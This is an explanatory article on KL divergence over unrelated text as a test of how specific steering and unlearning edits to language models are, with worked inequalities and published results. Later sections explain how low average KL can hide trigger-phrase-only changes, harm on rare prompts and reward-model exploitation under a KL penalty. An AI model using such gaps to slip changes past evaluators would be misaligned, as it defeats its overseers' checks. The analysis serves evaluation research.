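# KL divergence on unrelated text as a test of how specific an edit to a language model is

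## What the test measures and how it is computed

Researchers use KL divergence on unrelated text to check whether an edit to a language model has changed more than they intended. They run the original and edited models on the same passages, which should have nothing to do with the edit, and measure how much the models' predictions differ. An average close to zero is evidence that the edit was narrow.

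### Predictions, activations and edits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any context, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. To write text, a program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the context and repeats.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes in turning a context into a distribution over next tokens. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each token position has a vector called the residual stream. The vector starts as a numerical code for the token, and each layer adds its own output to it. The model converts the final vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and the softmax function rescales the logits into probabilities (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, *From Directions to Cones*,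 2025). A change to the vector at a middle layer therefore passes through all the later layers and can affect every logit, including those for tokens the researcher did not intend to affect.

An edit, in what follows, is any deliberate change to a model's activations or weights (the fixed numbers it acquires in training) that aims to alter one behaviour. Steering adds a vector v to the activations while the model runs:

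h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation vector and α sets the strength. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) obtained a steering vector by subtracting the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love". With this vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

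Researchers can also remove a direction. If v̂ has length 1, the product h·v̂ measures how much of h points along it, and

h ← h − (h·v̂)v̂

leaves only the part of h at right angles to v̂. Later layers can write the missing component back, which is why *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies the operation at all 80 layers of the model it studies.

Unlearning aims to stop a model from showing chosen knowledge or behaviour, usually by changing its weights. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) applies it to harmful answers, copyrighted text and factual errors. The paper uses a forget set, which holds examples of what the model should no longer produce, and a retain set (its "normal" data), on which the model's answers should stay the same. Its basic method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to increase the loss on the forget set, making those examples less probable.

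### Specificity

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) describes specificity as the absence of unintended side effects. The less an edit changes behaviour it was not meant to change, the more specific it is.

Success on the target behaviour cannot show that an edit is specific. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) uses the example of overrefusal, in which models that have learned to refuse harmful requests also refuse harmless ones, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. An edit that makes the model answer the prop-knife question counts as a success on the target, even if the model now answers everything, including questions about bomb-making. The paper therefore separately measures general abilities, behaviours close to the target (here, refusing harmful requests), and whether those nearby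 behaviours survive adversarial prompts. Unrelated text mainly tests general abilities.

Yao and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, it had stopped giving them, but when they asked it which language all people in Europe speak, it printed "### Answer:" over and over.

Stronger edits are also likely to be less specific. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, most of them forms of steering, on two Gemma 2 models. The effect on the target and the side effects generally grew together as the strength increased, so a large effect on the target is a reason to check more carefully for side effects.

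One way to check an edit for side effects is to list other behaviours and test each. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) does this for three open-weight models, measuring how steering each behaviour affects every other. This method covers only the behaviours on the list. Comparing outputs word for word needs no list, but it is far too strict. When *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed a random direction as a control, the behaviour under study remained, yet 42 of 50 completions in one run and 44 of 50 in another differed from the originals. KL divergence also needs no list, and it measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change.

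### KL divergence

Let P be the unedited model's next-token distribution in some context and Q the edited model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from one to the other is

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(w) ln(P(w) / Q(w))

with the sum running over every token w in the vocabulary. Each term takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and weights it by the unedited probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The total is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, although single terms can be negative. A token with P(w) = 0 contributes nothing, by convention. A token with Q(w) = 0 that the unedited model thought possible makes the whole sum infinite; softmax in exact arithmetic never yields a zero, so this arises only through rounding or truncation.

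Suppose the vocabulary has just three tokens, and the context is "The cat slept on the".

| Next token | Unedited | Edited | Term in KL(unedited \|\| edited) | Term in KL(edited \|\| unedited) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1079 | −0.0925 |
| sofa | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| roof | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.046 |

The edit moved a tenth of the probability from "mat" to "roof", and the KL divergence is 0.039 nats in one direction and 0.046 in the other. Because KL is not symmetric, it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

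The sum covers the whole vocabulary because an edit can change the probabilities of words other than the original and new answers. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues discuss an edit that relocates the Louvre from Paris to Rome. The existing specificity score compared only the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome". After the edit, mentioning the Louvre also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican", which that comparison could not detect. The researchers added KL divergence over all tokens to catch such shifts.

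### The procedure

A complete comparison of two models would cover every string they could possibly write. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain that this set is infinite and that no exact calculation is available for neural models in general. At a single step, though, the sum has only as many terms as the vocabulary has tokens, and a computer can evaluate it exactly. The specificity test uses these single-step values:

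1. Choose a reference corpus: texts or prompts with no supposed connection to the edit's target. Encyclopedia articles, web pages and everyday instructions are typical.
2. Run the unedited model over each text under teacher forcing and store its logits. Teacher forcing means that the model always receives the text's actual preceding tokens, whatever it would have written itself.
3. Run the edited model over the same tokens in the same way.
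4. At each scored position, turn both sets of logits into probabilities and compute KL over the whole vocabulary.
5. Average over the N scored positions, which gives the mean per-token KL: (1/N) Σ KL(Pᵢ || Qᵢ).

With teacher forcing, both models receive the same context at every position, so an early difference in their predictions cannot lead them to continue with different texts. But neither model generates text in this test, and scores on fixed text can mislead about what a model will generate. Yao and colleagues found that the loss on harmful examples rose above 60, an extremely high value, after about 200 batches of unlearning, while the model still produced harmful answers.

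Software for these steps exists, though its developers built it for a related purpose. *Perplexity*, the manual page for a tool in llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models, describes how to compare a compressed model with its full-precision original on the Wikitext-2 test set. The stored logits take up 11 GiB for LLaMA 2 and 37 GiB for LLaMA 3. To save space, the file holds them in a less precise number format, which alone produces a mean KL of about 0.00055 nats between LLaMA 3 8B and itself. In another comparison, of the same model in two 16-bit formats, the mean was 0.000025 and some positions had values slightly below zero, which is impossible for a true KL. Very small readings may therefore be only rounding error, and anyone who reports one should first measure the unedited model against itself. According to the manual, its figures are also not directly comparable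 with those of other projects, because they depend on implementation details.

### Choices a report must state

Two groups can follow the same five steps and get quite different numbers for the same edit.

The value of KL divergence depends on the order in which the two models are compared. The usual order, KL(unedited || edited), gives most weight to tokens to which the unedited model gave high probability. It therefore rises sharply when an edit makes those tokens very unlikely, but only mildly when an edit makes a previously unlikely token more likely. For example, if an edit raises an unwanted token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.05 and shrinks all the others in proportion, KL(unedited || edited) is 0.051 nats, while KL(edited || unedited) is 0.262. Yao and colleagues prefer the usual order because it pushes the unlearned model to keep covering everything the original covered.

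Studies differ most in which token positions they score. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues score one next token per prompt and average over prompts. Yao and colleagues score every token of a fixed response but none of the prompt, and they sum the values instead of averaging them because they use the total as a training objective. Yu and colleagues use 30-token continuations of instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction dataset. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steers only at the last token of 48-token Wikitext passages and measures the effect on the prediction there. A design like Duan's excludes effects that can build up through the context when a vector acts on every position of a long text. Similarly, scoring only the first token of an answer doesn't measure effects on the rest of the answer.

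The average KL can weight every token equally or every document equally. If one document has 1,000 tokens with a mean KL of 0.01 and another has 100 tokens with a mean KL of 0.12, pooling all tokens gives an average of 0.02, while averaging the two document means gives 0.065.

To reduce the file sizes given above, researchers may store only each position's most probable tokens. In the three-token example, keeping only "mat" and "sofa" and rescaling each pair of probabilities to add up to 1 lowers the divergence from 0.039 to 0.002, because the sum no longer includes "roof", the token whose probability rose. Dropping "roof" without rescaling gives 0.108. Grouping the dropped tokens into an "everything else" category would restore the correct value here, because the category would contain only "roof". In a real vocabulary it would contain thousands of tokens, and the divergence would not reflect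 any shifts in probability among them.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Many papers report cross-entropy or perplexity on the reference corpus, either alongside KL or instead of it, but these measure something different. The cross-entropy loss at one position is −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to the mean loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely options that would leave a model just as uncertain. The perplexity ratio, which Turner and colleagues use, is the edited model's perplexity divided by the unedited model's.

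In the cat example, if the corpus continues with "roof", the unedited model's loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30 and the edited model's is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Perplexity at this position halves, from 10 to 5, so by this measure the edit has improved the model. If the corpus continues with "mat" instead, the loss rises from 0.36 to 0.51. The KL divergence is still 0.039 nats in both cases, because it does not depend on which token comes next.

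Over many positions, such gains and losses can cancel. If the same pair of predictions occurred eleven times, with "mat" following nine times and "roof" twice, the mean loss would be 0.71 for both models. The perplexity ratio would be almost exactly 1, even though all eleven predictions had changed.

If the next tokens were random draws from the unedited model's own distribution, the two measures would agree on average, because the expected rise in loss would equal KL(unedited || edited). In the example, the expected rise is 0.7 × 0.154 − 0.1 × 0.693, or 0.039 again. But human writing does not follow the model's distribution, and an edit may happen to move the model's predictions closer to that writing.

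A model's loss can fall even as its predictions move away from the original model's. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B as one of the comparisons in *Inference-Time Intervention*, a study of steering towards truthful answers. The fine-tuned model's loss on web text fell from 2.16 to 2.10, while its KL from the original model was 0.01. The loss probably fell because the fine-tuning data included text from the same source. The change in predictions was slight, but the loss alone would have shown only an improvement.

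The difference also matters for training. Yao and colleagues first tried to preserve ordinary answers during unlearning by minimising cross-entropy on the retain set, but found that this did not work well. Minimising the divergence from the original model's predictions worked better.

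## What a low KL value proves mathematically

A low KL value limits how much an edit can have changed the probability of any output in the contexts where researchers measured it. Standard inequalities convert a KL value in nats into these limits. The limits are tight enough to be useful for a single token, but they weaken quickly for long responses and rare prompts.

### From nats to probabilities

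The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event, where an event is a token or a set of tokens. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their token probabilities. In the cat example, the edit moved 0.1 of the total probability from "mat" to "roof", so the TV was 0.1.

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, compares two upper limits on this distance. Pinsker's inequality is

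TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

| KL (nats) | Limit from Pinsker | Limit from Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 |
| 3 | none | 0.975 |

Above 2 nats, Pinsker's formula gives a limit greater than 1, which rules nothing out because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber limit stays below 1 for any finite KL, and it becomes the tighter of the two above 1.594 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018).

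Because of the square root, small KL values allow larger shifts in probability than they might seem to. At 0.01 nats, the probability of some event could still have risen or fallen by 7 percentage points. To guarantee that no event's probability has shifted by more than one percentage point, KL must be 0.0002 nats or less.

Total variation distance, unlike KL, is the same in both directions, so either KL value gives an upper limit on it, and the smaller value gives the tighter limit. For the cat sentence, KL values of 0.039 and 0.046 nats give limits of 0.139 and 0.152, while the true distance is 0.1.

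Pinsker's inequality also holds for averages. If the mean KL over a corpus is 0.01 nats, the mean total variation distance is at most 0.071, though the distance at a single position can be much larger.

### Behaviours computed from the output

Researchers usually care about behaviours such as refusing a request or giving a correct answer, which they detect by applying some procedure to the output. The procedure could be a keyword search, a human grader or another model. The data-processing inequality guarantees that applying any such procedure to the outputs of two models cannot increase the KL divergence between them. In the cat example, suppose a grader records only whether the cat slept on the roof. The two models' probabilities are then 0.1 and 0.2, and the divergence falls from 0.0386 to 0.0367 nats because the grader ignores the difference between "mat" and "sofa".

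For a behaviour that either occurs or does not, let p be its probability before the edit and q its probability after. The divergence between the two is

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and by the data-processing inequality it is at most KL(unedited || edited).

Canonne derives Pinsker's inequality from this fact. d(p, q) equals the integral of (p − x)/(x(1 − x)) from q to p. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, d(p, q) is at least the integral of 4(p − x) over the same range, which equals 2(p − q)². So 2(p − q)² ≤ KL for every event, and Pinsker's inequality is the case where the event is the one whose probability changed most.

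For rare behaviours, using d(p, q) directly gives a much tighter limit than Pinsker's inequality. At 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows a rise of 7 points. A behaviour that occurred half the time can rise by almost that much, to about 57%, but one that occurred 0.1% of the time can rise only to about 1.4%.

By the same reasoning, the average of a graded score that always lies between 0 and 1 can change by no more than the total variation distance.

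A high KL value, however, does not prove that any behaviour of interest has changed. Suppose "big" and "large" each had probability 0.5 in some context, and an edit changed these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.95. The KL divergence in that context would be 0.83 nats, but the meaning of the text would hardly change.

### Why KL makes weak edits look good

KL and probability respond differently to an edit's strength. Suppose an edit adds αs(w) to the logit of each token w, where α is the strength and s(w) stays fixed. For small α, the probability of w changes by about

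αP(w)(s(w) − s̄)

where s̄ is the average of s under the unedited distribution. This is proportional to α. The KL divergence from the unedited to the edited model is exactly

ln Σ P(w)e^(αs(w)) − αs̄.

If we expand this in powers of α, the first-order terms cancel and the leading term is ½α² times the variance of s. KL is zero when α is zero and cannot be negative for any other α, so its slope at zero must be zero, which is why the first-order terms cancel.

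Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, prove that the same rule holds for a steering vector added at a middle layer. For a small change δh to the activation vector,

KL ≈ ½ δhᵀGδh.

The matrix G combines how the later layers transform a small change with how sensitive the softmax is to the result at the current prediction. With δh = αv, doubling α multiplies KL by about four. The approximation's error grows with the cube of the change's size, so this rule fails for strong edits.

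Take a model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, and an edit that raises the logit of "yes":

| Amount added to the logit | Probability of "yes" | Change in probability | KL(unedited \|\| edited) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.0012 |
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.099 | 0.0199 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.482 | 1.33 |

In the first three rows, each doubling of strength doubles the change in probability and quadruples KL. Between the last two rows, strength rises tenfold, but KL rises 67-fold instead of 100-fold.

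A researcher can obtain a low KL value by weakening an edit. Halving the edit's strength halves its effect on probabilities and cuts the KL to a quarter. Two steering methods are comparable only if both have the same effect on the target, and Wang and colleagues match this effect before they compare KL.

The length of a steering vector is also a poor guide to its KL. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, Wang and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of G fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. Two vectors of equal length can therefore change the predictions by very different amounts.

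### Direction

KL(unedited || edited) and KL(edited || unedited) are nearly equal for small changes in the logits because they have the same second-order term. They differ substantially when an edit raises or lowers a probability by a large factor.

In the earlier example, raising an unwanted token's probability from 0.0001 to 5% gave a KL of 0.051 nats in the usual order and 0.262 in the other. If the token starts at 0.000001 instead, KL(unedited || edited) is still 0.051 nats, but KL(edited || unedited) rises to 0.49. KL(unedited || edited) gives the new token a weight of only 0.000001, so nearly the whole total comes from the other tokens, which each lost 5% of their probability and together contribute −ln 0.95, or 0.051. KL(edited || unedited) gives the new token a weight of 0.05 and multiplies that by the logarithm of its 50,000-fold increase, which is 10.8.

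If the token had started at one in a trillion, the first value would still be 0.051, but the second would be 1.18. More generally, suppose an edited model behaves exactly like the original except that, with probability a, it does something else. KL(unedited || edited) is then at most −ln(1 − a), however strange or harmful the other behavior is.

If an edit instead cuts a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.000001, the two values swap, and the usual KL(unedited || edited) is 0.49. Someone worried about new behaviour should also compute KL(edited || unedited), which needs no further runs because both values come from the same two sets of logits.

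### What happens inside the model

Near-zero probabilities are also why similar outputs do not guarantee similar internals. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) covers a family of models that includes language models. These models score each token by taking the dot product of the final activation vector and a vector for that token. If two such models have identical distributions in all contexts, and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map turns one model's internal vectors into the other's.

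The researchers prove that when two models' output distributions are close but not identical, a linear map need not relate their activation vectors. They construct a second model by rearranging the token vectors of the first and placing each activation vector at the same angle to its most likely token's vector as in the first model. As they lengthen the token vectors, both models become almost certain of the same next token, and the KL divergence between them approaches zero. The activation vectors do not change, and no linear map relates the two sets. The models still rank the unlikely tokens differently, but those tokens have too little probability to affect KL.

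A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, relates KL to the size of the logit changes. To measure that size, shift each model's logits to average zero, sum the squared changes across the vocabulary, and average the sum over contexts. KL is at most half this average, so small logit changes guarantee a small KL. The reverse bound requires every token to have probability at least τ in both models, and the average is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times KL. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL of 0.01 nats would allow an average of more than 230,000, which makes the reverse bound too loose to be useful in practice.

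Both papers concern the last layer. The 2025 theorem shows only that such pairs of models exist, and ordinary steering may well not produce them. The gap matters most to anyone who plans to read the edited model's activations, for instance with a probe (a simple classifier that detects a concept in them). The 2026 paper reports that, on one image dataset, concepts were no longer linearly separable in the internal vectors of a student model trained to match its teacher by KL.

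### From one token to a whole response

The probability that a model gives to a response is the product of its next-token probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses is also a sum:

KL(responses) = Σ E[KL at position t].

This is the chain rule. The expectation E runs over contexts that the first-named model, here the unedited one, would write.

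A mean of 0.01 nats over 300 tokens therefore adds up to 3 nats. The limit on total variation distance, which was 0.07 for a single token, is 0.975 for the whole response. By the data-processing inequality, 3 nats are enough to take a behaviour from 1% of responses to about 95%. The divergence need not be spread evenly across tokens for this to happen. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) found near-zero divergence at more than 83% of token positions in one model after reinforcement learning, and at more than 98% in another.

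These are worst cases. For most edits with a sequence KL of 3 nats, much of the divergence will come from changes in wording, but the limit is the same for those edits as for one that changes a refusal into an answer.

Canonne uses the two inequalities to work out how many tosses it takes to tell a biased coin from a fair one, and the same reasoning applies to text. Suppose an observer must decide which of two equally likely models wrote a passage, and the KL is 0.01 nats per token. The observer needs at least 128 tokens to be right 90% of the time and at least 323 to be right 99% of the time, so a short sample from the edited model may look normal just because it is short.

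Longer responses need a lower KL per token for the same guarantee. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) considers 4,096-token responses from two versions of a model whose per-token KL never exceeds 0.0001 nats in any context. The KL over the whole response can still reach 0.41 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality the probability of some behaviour could differ by up to 45 percentage points.

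The limit on whole responses already allows for small early differences that lead the edited model into contexts the original would seldom reach, and it can be computed without generating text from the edited model. But the contexts must be generated by the unedited model, and the usual specificity test takes them from an existing corpus through teacher forcing. Adding up the KL values along an encyclopedia article therefore does not give the divergence between the two models' responses to any prompt.

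A corpus average supports a narrower statement about a single next token. As Nielsen and colleagues note in the 2025 paper, the average KL over a dataset equals the KL between two distributions over pairs of a dataset context and a next token. So if each model writes one token at a random position in the corpus, the limit of 0.07 holds for a mean KL of 0.01. The limit does not extend to a second token, because each model would then be continuing text that includes its own first token.

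A researcher can get a limit on whole responses by having the unedited model write the reference texts. Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that samples responses from the first of the two models, computes the exact KL at each position and adds the values up. They prove that it is correct on average and no noisier than the common alternative, which averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for each sampled text and can even come out negative. When the models respond to prompts, researchers usually average the result over a set of them, and the limit then applies to prompts of that sort.

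### Rare prompts

Averaging over prompts creates a further gap. Suppose an edit raises a harmful response from 1% to 50% on certain prompts. On each of them, the KL between the models' responses must be at least

d(0.01, 0.5) = 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) = 0.64 nats.

For a 200-token response, that is 0.0032 nats per token. If one prompt in 1,000 is of this kind and the edit has no effect on the others, the minimum adds about 0.000003 nats to the per-token mean. The llama.cpp manual reported a mean of 0.000025 nats between two 16-bit versions of the same model, about eight times as much. An edit that makes the model harmful on one prompt in 1,000 could therefore produce a lower mean KL than a change of number format.

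The calculation also assumes that the test set contains affected prompts in their true proportion, but a random sample of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none.

Li, Liu and colleagues prove that the average KL alone cannot bound the KL on the worst context. Their proof uses one context that occurs with probability p and has a KL of 1 nat, while every other context has a KL of zero. The average KL is therefore p nats, which can be arbitrarily small while the worst-case KL remains 1 nat.

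A low average KL limits how many prompts an edit can have affected strongly. Raising the probability of some type of response from 1% to 50% requires a KL of at least 0.64 nats on that prompt. Because KL is never negative, the share of prompts with a KL that high cannot exceed the average KL per response divided by 0.64. With 200-token responses and a mean of 0.00001 nats per token, the average per response is 0.002 nats, so at most about one prompt in 320 can have changed that much. With a mean of 0.01 nats per token, the average per response is 2 nats, and every prompt could have changed that much.

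Whether one prompt in 1,000 matters depends on how much the model is used. Over a billion requests, it would mean a million affected prompts and about 490,000 additional harmful responses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this problem without relying on averages. They estimate each query's probability of producing an unwanted behaviour and track how the largest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. This let them forecast the emergence of unwanted behaviour across up to three orders of magnitude of query volume.

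A low mean KL on the corpus does not bound the KL on inputs outside it. An edit to the weights might change the model's output only when a certain phrase appears in the context, and the mean KL would then be exactly zero on a corpus without that phrase. A steering vector added at every position is less likely to be so selective, but this is an expectation about how models work and does not follow from the inequalities. How far a result carries over to other text depends on the choice of corpus.

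### Unbounded harms

All the limits so far apply to probabilities or to scores with a fixed range. The harm a response causes may have no fixed range, in which case a low KL does not limit the expected harm.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers using this method train a model to get high scores from a reward model, a learned and imperfect stand-in for human judgement. To keep the new model from exploiting the reward model's imperfections, they penalise its KL divergence from the original. This penalty uses KL(new || original), which corresponds to KL(edited || unedited), the reverse of the usual order in specificity tests.

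Whether a low KL limits how much the average outcome can rise depends on how quickly extreme outcomes become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the original model's outcomes are heavy-tailed, then for any target average and any KL above zero, some new distribution achieves that average within that KL. The construction raises the probability of outcomes above a threshold t to c/t, for a fixed constant c. This adds at least about c to the average, because those outcomes are all larger than t. As t increases, the KL goes to zero.

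Suppose the harm from the unedited model exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1, which makes the average harm 2. One edit raises the chance of harm above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 100. The average rises to about 22, and KL(edited || unedited) is 0.082 nats. Another edit raises the chance of harm above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. The average again rises to about 22, but the KL is 0.00015 nats.

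This is impossible with a light tail. If the chance of exceeding x were e^(−x), raising the probability of outcomes above t to 10/t would require a KL of close to 10 nats for any large t. Kwa and colleagues prove that for light-tailed outcomes a limit on KL limits the average, and that the average returns to its original value as KL goes to zero. They also extend the heavy-tailed result to language models that write one token at a time, with KL measured per token.

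A specificity test usually measures KL(unedited || edited). A low value in this order does not limit how much expected harm can rise, even if harm has a light tail under the unedited model. Suppose an edited model behaves like the original except for a 0.0001 chance of causing harm of size 1,000,000. By the −ln(1 − a) limit, KL(unedited || edited) is then at most about 0.0001 nats, but expected harm rises by about 100. Limiting the rise requires a cap on the harm itself. If harm always lies between zero and H, its expected value can rise by at most H times the total variation distance.

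The theorems show that such distributions exist, but not whether training or steering would ever produce one. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using tens of thousands of random and model-written texts, and the scores appeared mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats from the original, and its average reward would be only 0.026 higher. These tests measured reward scores, but harm in the world may be distributed differently. For example, financial returns, which a stock-trading agent would try to maximise, are known to be heavy-tailed.

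## Reported measurements for edits to activations

Published KL values for edits to activations range from less than 0.001 nats to almost 2. The edits account for only part of that range, because researchers also chose different texts, scored different positions and steered at different strengths. Some of the best-known early work relied mainly on perplexity and used KL only on short prompts.

### Activation addition

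Turner and colleagues call their method activation addition. Their main example uses GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a vector made by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings". They added this vector at layer 16 with a coefficient, or strength, of 1.

One test for side effects used 300,000 documents sampled from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Half of the documents contained wedding-related words. The vector improved the model's predictions more on documents with more of these words, and it made little difference on unrelated documents.

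They then compared the vector with a prompt, which was simply the word "weddings" placed in front of each sentence:

| Perplexity ratio | Wedding vector | "weddings" as a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding-related sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

On wedding sentences, the vector lowered the average loss by 0.134 nats per token and the prompt lowered it by 0.117. On unrelated sentences, the vector lowered the loss by 0.006 nats, while the prompt raised it by 0.124.

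By this measure the vector was much more specific than the prompt, but the prompt was a weak baseline. Putting "weddings" at the start of a sentence about something else is odd in itself, and a real user would write an instruction instead. The researchers wanted to know whether the vector works just like an extra token, and the difference on unrelated text suggests that it does not.

The predictions on unrelated text may have changed despite the ratio of 0.994, since gains at some positions could have cancelled losses at others, as in the cat example.

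The ratio also excludes predictions at the first few token positions of a text, the only positions that activation addition changes directly. The vector could affect the scored predictions only through attention, which lets a model use activations from earlier positions. Predictions at the modified positions may be much worse, since the researchers found that adding a vector at the last position of a prompt reliably broke the syntax of what followed. In a 20-token sentence, two modified positions with a KL of 3 nats each would add 0.3 nats to the mean.

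The result for the wedding vector does not carry over to other vectors. The researchers used a "Love" minus "Hate" vector to make OPT, another language model, continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. A separate model scored the fluency of the continuations, and their perplexity rose from 9.4 without steering to 21.0 with it. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because a positive ending to a negative review is surprising even when it is well written.

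The researchers computed KL on individual prompts. For "I'm excited because I'm going to a", the token "wedding" contributed 0.781 nats to the divergence and the next-largest contributor only 0.024. Since "wedding" was the target, most of this divergence was the intended effect. The calculation used KL(edited || unedited), which is suited to finding tokens that an edit has promoted. Such tokens contribute positive amounts, as "roof" did in the cat example.

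They also compared an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector with a random vector of the same length, over dozens of prompts. Here they used KL(unedited || edited), so the values are not comparable with those for the wedding vector. The anger vector generally changed the predictions less than the random one, which they took as a sign that its effects were more targeted.

That conclusion needs more support. A lower KL at equal length shows that the model's predictions are less sensitive to the anger vector than to the random one, but this could be because the anger vector has little effect of any kind. To show that it is targeted, the researchers would have to measure anger in the output at the same strength. They matched the random vector's length to the anger vector's at a coefficient of 1, but their examples of angry text used a coefficient of 10, which made the vector nearly ten times as long as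 the activations it modified.

### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues did measure KL on general text, using a subset of OpenWebText. Their method, inference-time intervention, steers a model towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on true and false answers to the questions and record the output of each attention head. Heads are the parts of a layer that carry information between token positions.
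2. Train a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and select the heads whose probes are most accurate. The researchers settled on 48 heads.
3. For each selected head, find the direction from its average activation on false answers to its average on true ones.
4. As the model writes, shift each selected head along its direction by α times σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction.

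Unlike activation addition, this method changes the activations at every token position, as Turner and colleagues point out.

The table below gives results for LLaMA-7B and for Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that other developers fine-tuned from it. The combined score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score high by always replying "I have no comment".

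| Model and edit | Truthful answers (%) | Combined score (%) | Change in loss | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Using 5% of the questions* | | | | |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuning | 31.6 → 47.1 | 30.5 → 36.1 | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA-7B, intervention | 31.6 → 49.1 | 30.5 → 43.5 | +0.32 | 0.40 |
| *Using two-fold cross-validation* | | | | |
| Alpaca, intervention | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | +0.36 | 0.61 |
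| Vicuna, intervention | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | +0.73 | 1.41 |
| LLaMA-7B, intervention | 31.6 → 45.1 | 30.5 → 42.3 | +0.25 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA-7B, probe's direction | 31.6 → 36.3 | 30.5 → 34.8 | +0.05 | 0.06 |
| LLaMA-7B, random direction | 31.6 → 32.3 | 30.5 → 31.2 | +0.03 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-7B, no selection of heads | 31.6 → 37.1 | 30.5 → 35.4 | +0.03 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-7B, individually selected activations | 31.6 → 55.3 | 30.5 → 39.2 | +1.85 | 1.95 |

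These are large values. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance could be as high as 0.45 for a mean KL of 0.40 nats, and 0.84 for 1.41 nats. The increase in loss of 0.32 is equivalent to a perplexity ratio of 1.38, and Vicuna's increase of 0.73 to a ratio of 2.08. As a rough comparison, activation addition's wedding vector had a ratio of 0.994 on unrelated sentences.

The two parts of the table come from different protocols. For the comparison with fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used 5% of the questions, about 40, and averaged three runs. For the other part, they used two-fold cross-validation. They found the directions with one half of the questions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

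Two papers report the same intervention on LLaMA-7B with similar combined scores (43.5 and 42.3) but different KL values (0.40 and 0.27 nats). The standard deviation of the 0.27 figure was 0.07 over five runs, so part of the difference may be chance. Part may also come from estimating the directions with few questions. A difference of 0.1 nats between two papers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one method is more specific.

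The order of the KL divergence is also uncertain, because the researchers describe it as comparing predictions "post- versus pre-intervention", which could mean either order. The losses fit the usual order, KL(unedited || edited), which should roughly equal the rise in loss on text like the unedited model's own. LLaMA-7B learned to predict text much like OpenWebText, and its rise in loss is close to the reported KL divergence in most rows: 0.25 and 0.27, for example, or 1.85 and 1.95.

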